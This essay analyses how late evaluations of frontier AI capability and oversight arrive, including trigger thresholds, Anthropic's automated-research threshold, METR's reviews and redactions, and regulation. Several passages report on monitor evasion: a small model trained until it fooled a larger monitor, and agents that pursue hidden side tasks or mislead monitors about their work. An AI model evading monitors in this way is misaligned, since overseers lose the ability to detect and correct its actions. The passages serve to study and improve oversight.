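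Choosing the next task also requires knowing how hard tasks are for AI, and the time they take humans can be a poor guide. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, so a program that selected tasks by human time could spend a long time in that range with results that reveal little about the model. Difficulty estimates based on earlier models' results would work better, but they would be misleading if the new model had different strengths, for example because its training concentrated on one kind of task.

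Adaptive testing would also help testers avoid rerunning old models when they replace a suite. When METR moved to its enlarged version in January 2026, it recalculated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had one. METR explains that some older models were no longer available, some needed major changes to the testing software, and others had been far from the frontier when they came out. If testers add tasks gradually to one large collection and estimate all the difficulties together, a model that took an old selection stays on the same scale as one that takes a new selection, without being rerun.

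No method of selecting tasks can make up for a suite that has too few hard ones. METR's enlarged suite had five tasks of 16 hours or more, so a program looking for 43 informative tasks for Claude Mythos Preview would have run out almost immediately. Reusing the best tasks for every model also makes them more likely to leak into training data.

### Predicting a model's results before it exists

If a developer could predict a large model's test results from smaller models, it would have an answer before it started training the large model. The delay would then no longer include the time spent building tests, getting access to the model and running the tests, except where these were needed to check the prediction.

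Errors grow quickly when small models are used to predict a large model's horizon. For example, a developer might train small models with 1%, 3% and 10% of the planned computing power and measure horizons of 10, 20 and 40 minutes. The horizon doubles each time computing power roughly triples. The full model is two more steps away, so the prediction is 160 minutes. If each small model's 95% interval runs from half to twice its estimate, the interval for the large model runs from 36 minutes to 12 hours. That may be narrow enough for planning a test suite, but it is too wide for most safety decisions.

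The interval is valid only if the pattern continues, and it may not if the developer gives the large model more reinforcement learning, a new architecture or better tools. Small models score zero on the tasks most relevant to danger, and three zeros can't be used to predict when the first success will come. The prediction then has to rely on easier tasks whose scores are known to rise together with scores on the dangerous ones.

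Predictions from past trends can be badly wrong. Forecasts of the time horizon without written reasoning proved far too low within months. On the speed of research, thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's estimate was 1.9 times. These forecasters were all well informed, and they all underestimated progress, which is the error that matters most for safety.

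A company can use a prediction if it records the prediction in advance and later checks it against the result. If the last five predictions were each within a factor of two of the result, the sixth deserves more weight than one from an untested method. Predictions that are repeatedly too low reveal a problem early, even if nobody knows the cause.

### Tests that run during training

A developer can shorten the time it takes to access a checkpoint and run tests on it by having a program test each checkpoint as soon as training saves it. An embedded evaluator could receive the results the same day. The tests would have to be small, so adaptive selection would suit them well.

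The cheapest measurement is the perplexity that a model reaches in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has called on other developers to follow it in publishing this figure. Measuring perplexity requires no task writers or human baselines, and perplexity doesn't saturate the way a benchmark does. But it depends on the text used and on how a model divides text into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both before anyone could compare their figures.

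To establish that the measure gives early warning, a developer would also need to show that perplexity at a checkpoint predicts what the model can do after the rest of its training. A published series of finished models doesn't show this. Much of a model's skill with tools comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so two models with the same perplexity could have very different horizons, and a reassuring figure at the end of pretraining may soon be out of date.

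Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a test has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating that a model has crossed a threshold, and the developer runs it every week for 13 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 49%. Requiring two alarms in a row cuts this to about 3% but delays detection by one week. These figures assume that errors are independent. Weekly tests that use the same tasks will share some errors, so the second alarm should come from different tasks.

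A week is short compared with a doubling time of 3.6 months, but that figure is for the whole industry. A single training run can take a model from no capability to the best in the field, so the developer has to set the testing interval by how fast its own checkpoints improve. More frequent tests also don't shorten human review. If people need a week to decide whether a test run involved cheating, daily tests will only create a backlog, and the developer will have to act on unreviewed scores or wait.

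### Keeping oversight measurements up to date

Repeating the main oversight tests for each new model would shorten the delay from an open-ended wait to days or weeks. In late 2025, METR planned to start systematically tracking models' unintended behaviour in 2026. By its February report, it was exploring how companies might track and investigate real cases, and whether highly realistic simulations could get around models' awareness of tests. This work was at an earlier stage than METR's measurement of time horizons, which it had introduced almost a year before.

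Each round has to be large enough to show a decline. If a monitor catches 95% of planted cases with one model and 90% with the next, a company needs about 430 cases per round for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 cases per round, the company would usually miss the decline, even though the share of bad actions that escape would have doubled.

Repeating a test can make its results misleading. If developers use the planted cases to improve their monitors, the detection rate on those cases will rise whether or not the monitors get better at catching anything else. A company should keep some cases secret from the team that builds the monitors and replace a share of them in every round, keeping the rest so that results can be compared across rounds.

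### Predicting how monitors will do against stronger models

A repeated test still shows a decline only after the stronger model exists. METR wants to predict the decline beforehand. In its tests of agents that attempt a hidden second task, detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the agent and the monitor, so a company might be able to forecast when a monitor will become too weak.

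In an invented example, a monitor catches 90% of hidden tasks when the agent's time horizon equals its own, and 80% when the agent's is four times as long. The odds of detection fall from 9:1 to 4:1 over two doublings, a factor of 1.5 per doubling. If that continues, the monitor will catch 54% when the agent's horizon is 32 times as long as its own. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a company that started with an agent and monitor of equal horizon and never replaced the monitor would reach that rate in 18 months. It would have to upgrade the monitor within about seven months to keep detection above 80%.

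METR's other results show how such a forecast could fail. How a model was prompted greatly affected how well monitors could read it. In another experiment, METR trained a model with 8 billion parameters directly against a monitor based on GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates to be about 25 times as large, and the small model learned to fool the monitor. A curve based on relative strength would have predicted that the monitor would easily catch the smaller model, so such a curve can't be trusted for a model whose training has rewarded it, even by accident, for getting past monitors.

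Monitors that read the model's reasoning may also lose an advantage they have had so far. When a model worked on a problem in one science while trying to convince the monitor that it was working in another, the monitor usually caught it because the model had written out its plan. A forecast based on those results assumes that stronger models will keep writing out their plans. A company could test this assumption by running each monitor with and without access to the reasoning and forecasting both detection rates, and it would be safer to plan around the lower forecast.

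## Turning measurements into reports, triggers and decisions

A company that knows how late its measurements arrive can allow for the delay by setting a trigger below the level that worries it. A trigger is a measured value at which the company has promised to do something specific.

### How far below the danger level

If capability doubles every D months, and L months pass between a change and the moment when new safeguards are working, then

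trigger = danger level / 2^(L/D)

Suppose a company decides that a model with a 50% time horizon of 64 hours would be dangerous without much stronger security. Measuring the horizon and improving the security take six months in all, and horizons double every 3.6 months. Six months is then 1.67 doublings, or 3.2-fold growth, so the trigger belongs at about 20 hours. The right value changes a great deal with the lag and the pace:

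| Total lag | Doubling every 3 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 32 hours | 36 hours | 45 hours |
| 6 months | 16 hours | 20 hours | 32 hours |
| 12 months | 4 hours | 6 hours | 16 hours |

The time between tests adds to the lag. If the company tests every two months, a model could pass the trigger the day after a test, so the company should plan for eight months and set the trigger at 14 hours.

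The trigger has to be lower still to allow for measurement error. If the interval around each estimate is as wide as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6 (5 to 66 hours), a model with a true horizon of 20 hours could easily be estimated at 10. To be 95% sure of noticing by the time the true horizon reaches 20 hours, the company has to act on any estimate above about 7 hours. If the interval were only 8 to 18 hours, it could wait for an estimate of about 14.

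A low trigger causes more false alarms. On average, the 7-hour trigger goes off 5.6 months earlier than the company needs, and the 14-hour trigger 1.8 months earlier. If the safeguards cost $10 million a month in delayed releases and staff time, the better test saves about $38 million, which would pay for many long tasks. Frequent false alarms also give staff a reason to argue for a higher trigger, and the company may raise it just before a real alarm.

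A company can limit the cost by setting several triggers. Security work that takes half a year has to start at 20 hours, but restricting which employees may use a model can wait until 53 hours because it might take only a month, including the test.

For half of 2026, nobody could have told whether a model had reached the 20-hour trigger, because METR's suite didn't give reliable readings above 16 hours. When METR released a new suite in November, the best models were completing tasks of about a week. If a week is taken as 40 hours, that is past the trigger, and the uncertainty in the estimated task times is wide enough to include 64 hours. A company that relies on a test should therefore also treat the test's saturation as a trigger.

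Naam would probably call this a false alarm, since he finds that agents' horizons are far shorter on real work than on benchmarks. He may be right about a danger such as sabotaged research, which involves messy work and a lot of judgment. The benchmark figure is a better guide for cyberattacks, because an agent can check whether it has broken in and try again. The company has to choose the danger level for a particular harm and measure it with the same test as the trigger.

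### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has a trigger that concerns the pace of its research. It is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and there are two ways to reach it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, quotes both from the policy. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic says it isn't close to that. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would normally take two. It has several conditions:

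- The pace has to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration.
- Anthropic must either observe the doubling or expect it.

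The word "expect" makes the threshold trigger early, as a margin below a danger level does. Test scores reflect research a company has already done, so a threshold that required an observed doubling would always trigger late.

However, no instrument can measure whether this threshold has been crossed. Assessors have to estimate how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, judge causes and make a forecast, and two honest assessors can differ on all three. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated threshold for AI R&D among the policy changes, so assessments from before and after the update may not be comparable.

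### A year of assessments

METR found fault with Anthropic's case well before the autumn. In May 2026 METR judged that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One complaint was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all the research. The later events follow closely on one another, partly because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors:

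| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| August | Anthropic puts the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Anthropic tells investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its investigation and a review of the August report |
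| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.2 and says, with some uncertainty, that this model has not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and on its overall pace |

The last two entries are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the research. Zinner found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A reader who followed only the company's safety publications could have missed the decision.

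In the argument about August, the numbers differ very little and the tone differs more. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

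METR is right about that. Nobody can measure acceleration to within 0.03, and a reader who sees "less than a factor of 2" could reasonably picture 1.3. Of the reasons METR could publish, this is the main one for its finding that the public report understated the acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It said the models could plausibly have crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

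By October the case was stronger but not settled. METR estimated that Anthropic's index scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the pace had at least doubled, leaving aside doubts about the index itself. Ajeya Cotra's view that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold is compatible with this, because the policy also counts an expected doubling.

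According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run and that bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump, so the figure may be too high. Allowing for the jump, progress is only 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were never METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

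Shlegeris's reply may well be correct, but it can only persuade people who already trust METR. Better support comes from the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced after trying to check part of it with public data. METR also repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly every version gave a factor of around two.

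Anthropic's decision of 10 November formally activated the trigger, but outsiders can't check whether the evidence justified that decision. The company didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. The material that METR saw but could not publish included forecasts for future models.

### What the trigger set off

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to plans more than to deadlines. According to Zinner, the most concrete plan is an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company records all critical AI development and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment. It wants its own testers to find more ways round its safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined. It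 recommends stricter measures for the industry as a whole, but says it can't commit to them alone. On its own next steps, it told investors that it was "evaluating the implications".

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes two measures that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November. The company will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment first. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt.

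The delay is poor evidence that the trigger worked, because Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and it decided that it had met the threshold two weeks after telling them.

The 14-day rule leaves just enough time for one standard evaluation before the model starts helping to build its successor, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to run and check the tests behind a time horizon. Fourteen days is far too short for anything like METR's 11-week investigation. Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, which would leave time for an 11-week investigation if the wait were at least 77 days.

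The Tech Trenches article objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify any of this. No outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. The article still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. That is a fair reading, and an outside evaluator could easily improve the situation by confirming the two dates without learning anything about how Anthropic trains the model.

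### What evaluators may see and publish

METR did four pieces of work with Anthropic in 2026 that show how much the terms of access can vary:

| Work | What METR could see | What the company could do to the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review of the February report's section on automated research | The report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | METR had no specific redactions to comment on, but the report relied heavily on private evidence |
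| Pilot with four companies, February and March | The best internal models with their raw reasoning, and private evidence about how the company controls its agents | Approve which private evidence METR disclosed, with no editorial control |
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto the whole review or redact any part |
| Investigation of AI's effect on research, August to October | Internal scores, computing figures, forecasts, staff interviews | Redact any private information |

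Companies with more power to censor a report did not always censor more. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have blocked their work but made no redactions. For the four-company pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where marked in the text, no redacted information mattered to the conclusions. METR first wrote a private report for each company and then asked which evidence it could make public, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's own account.

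The autumn investigation had the deepest access and the heaviest redactions. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. According to thezvi, METR accepted redactions in return for data and help from two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers on the subject, who met METR often and did analysis for it. METR and Anthropic agreed to leave the most sensitive topics out of the staff interviews.

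METR had the right to disclose redactions and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. By METR's own standard, the published version therefore doesn't let the public judge the evidence for itself.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, worsening the risk METR is worried about. He thinks Anthropic made the right call, but describes it as a trade-off the company is still weighing.

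The roadmap argument is a good reason to withhold training methods and any breakdown that shows which of them worked, but a much weaker reason to withhold a total. A rival can't copy anything from the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic evidently came to agree, because METR was able to publish the figure of 1.97 in November. Anthropic could have published both the sentence and the figure in August.

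### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to make such one-off negotiations less important. Someone who works in the company every week can notice a change of pace as it happens, without first having to request the right data. Amodei proposed the idea for the whole industry in September 2026 and named METR as a suitable evaluator. KSL reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said he also supported giving independent evaluators access like an employee's.

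The arrangement was still new in late 2026, and METR's autumn reports were not produced under it. McCandlish says that the investigation of Anthropic's research began well before the commitment to embedded evaluators and is separate from it. Jurkovic and colleagues also began their review before Anthropic announced its new terms for evaluators. They did not have the access described in the announcement, and they expect different terms in future. So far, Anthropic has named an evaluator and promised it places for six staff. OpenAI's commitment rests on Altman's public support, which does not specify what an evaluator there may read or publish.

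Those details matter more than whether an evaluator is called "embedded". An evaluator who can see everything but needs permission to publish is in the same position as METR was in October. At a minimum, the terms should let evaluators publish their overall conclusion, report a crossed threshold within a fixed number of days, and disclose when the company has refused a request. They should also protect evaluators from losing access because of what they found.

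### What governments can require

Governments can obtain a company's information without its permission and, unlike newspapers, can keep it secret. Congress could do this now by subpoenaing Anthropic, which would let it read METR's report in full. The writer Kelsey Piper suggested this, and thezvi supports the idea. But a subpoena only provides information from one point in time, and the pace of research has to be measured repeatedly.

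The European Union has the widest standing powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. It can demand documents and information from developers, test models itself and impose fines. Developers of the most powerful models must assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. Those that signed the Act's code of practice also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of these models. With some exceptions, they update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, a period in which time horizons would grow 3.2-fold.

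The Act's main gap is that these duties apply only to models a company places on the EU market. A model that an American developer uses only for its own research may never be covered, even if it is the one speeding up AI development.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers such models directly. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, a period in which models' time horizons grow 1.8-fold, unless they choose another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

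This fits the problem best so far, but California gets summaries of assessments that the developers design themselves. A summary that repeated the wording of Anthropic's public August report would probably have satisfied the law, and the state would have learned no more than everyone else did.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less time than California allows, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

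The federal government has mostly encouraged companies to police themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor with a broad brief could examine internal models and monitors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. NIST AI 800-4, a document from the US standards agency, addresses monitoring after deployment. NIST doesn't regulate companies, so the document can influence what they choose to record but gives officials no right to see the records.

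| Instrument | Internal models | Oversight measures | Pace of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Doubtful unless the company also sells the model in the EU | The Commission can ask for them; no set measure | No set measure; reports about every six months |
| California's act | Yes, through risk summaries | Incidents, but no detection rates | No set measure; summaries about every three months |
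| New York's act | Not yet in force | Incident reports within 72 hours, from 2027 | No set measure |
| White House accord | Depends on the auditor's brief | Internal controls, on a voluntary basis | No enforceable duty |
| NIST AI 800-4 | Concerns systems already in use | Guidance on monitoring | Not its subject |

The last column is the weakest. EU and California regulators can learn of an accident within days or weeks, but no law requires a developer to report its acceleration factor, its monitors' detection rate on planted cases, or the results of anything like a comprehension audit.

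### Measurement by people with a stake in the result

Nearly all the evidence on these questions comes from AI companies or from evaluators they have given access. The companies have a stake in the results and decide what outsiders can see, which limits even an evaluator that never softens its findings. METR takes no payment from the companies but, according to KSL, uses their free computing credits for its own research as well as for evaluations.

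The August report illustrates the problem. Anthropic wrote it, chose which estimate to print, and had a commercial reason to prefer a reassuring one. The truth became public three months later because Anthropic had invited METR in. If it hadn't, the public's best figure would still be "less than a factor of 2".

There are decent replies to this objection. METR has twice in six months published conclusions that embarrassed its host, and it kept its access. The incentives also don't all point the same way. The Tech Trenches article suggests that AI companies may exaggerate danger because it makes their products sound powerful, and a company about to sell shares may be happy for investors to hear that its research has doubled in speed. The results may still be biased, but because the direction is unknown, a reader can't correct for the bias by assuming that the true figure is higher. And as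 McCandlish says, most of the research happens inside these companies, so an evaluator who refused all cooperation with them would have very little to measure.

None of this helps with a company that doesn't want to cooperate. METR's investigation covered one developer, which volunteered. Naam's analysis uses hardly any Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so even two fairly open companies are hard to compare.

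A legal duty to report a few indicators would address this better than more invitations would. Every large developer could file the same short list with a regulator each quarter, in confidence:

1. the date on which each internal model finished training, with its score on an agreed set of tests;
2. the share of computing power that goes to running AI for the company's own research;
3. the detection rate of its monitors on planted cases, with the number of cases;
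4. any change in its assessment of its own safety thresholds, with the evidence, within 15 days.

Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, and outsiders got a measurement of it in November. If filings were due two weeks after the end of each reporting period, a regulator would have had the score by mid-October with quarterly filings, or by mid-August with monthly ones. Companies already hold most of these figures, so the main work would be agreeing on definitions. They could also report pretraining perplexity with little extra work once they agree on how to measure it.

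The strongest objection is that companies would train their models and organise themselves to score well on whatever measures the law names. The regulator would need secret tests that it replaces regularly, and governments struggle to match the salaries AI companies pay the technical staff who could write them. It could contract that work out to evaluators like METR, who would then have legal backing for their data requests. A developer could no longer end an inconvenient evaluation by withdrawing access.
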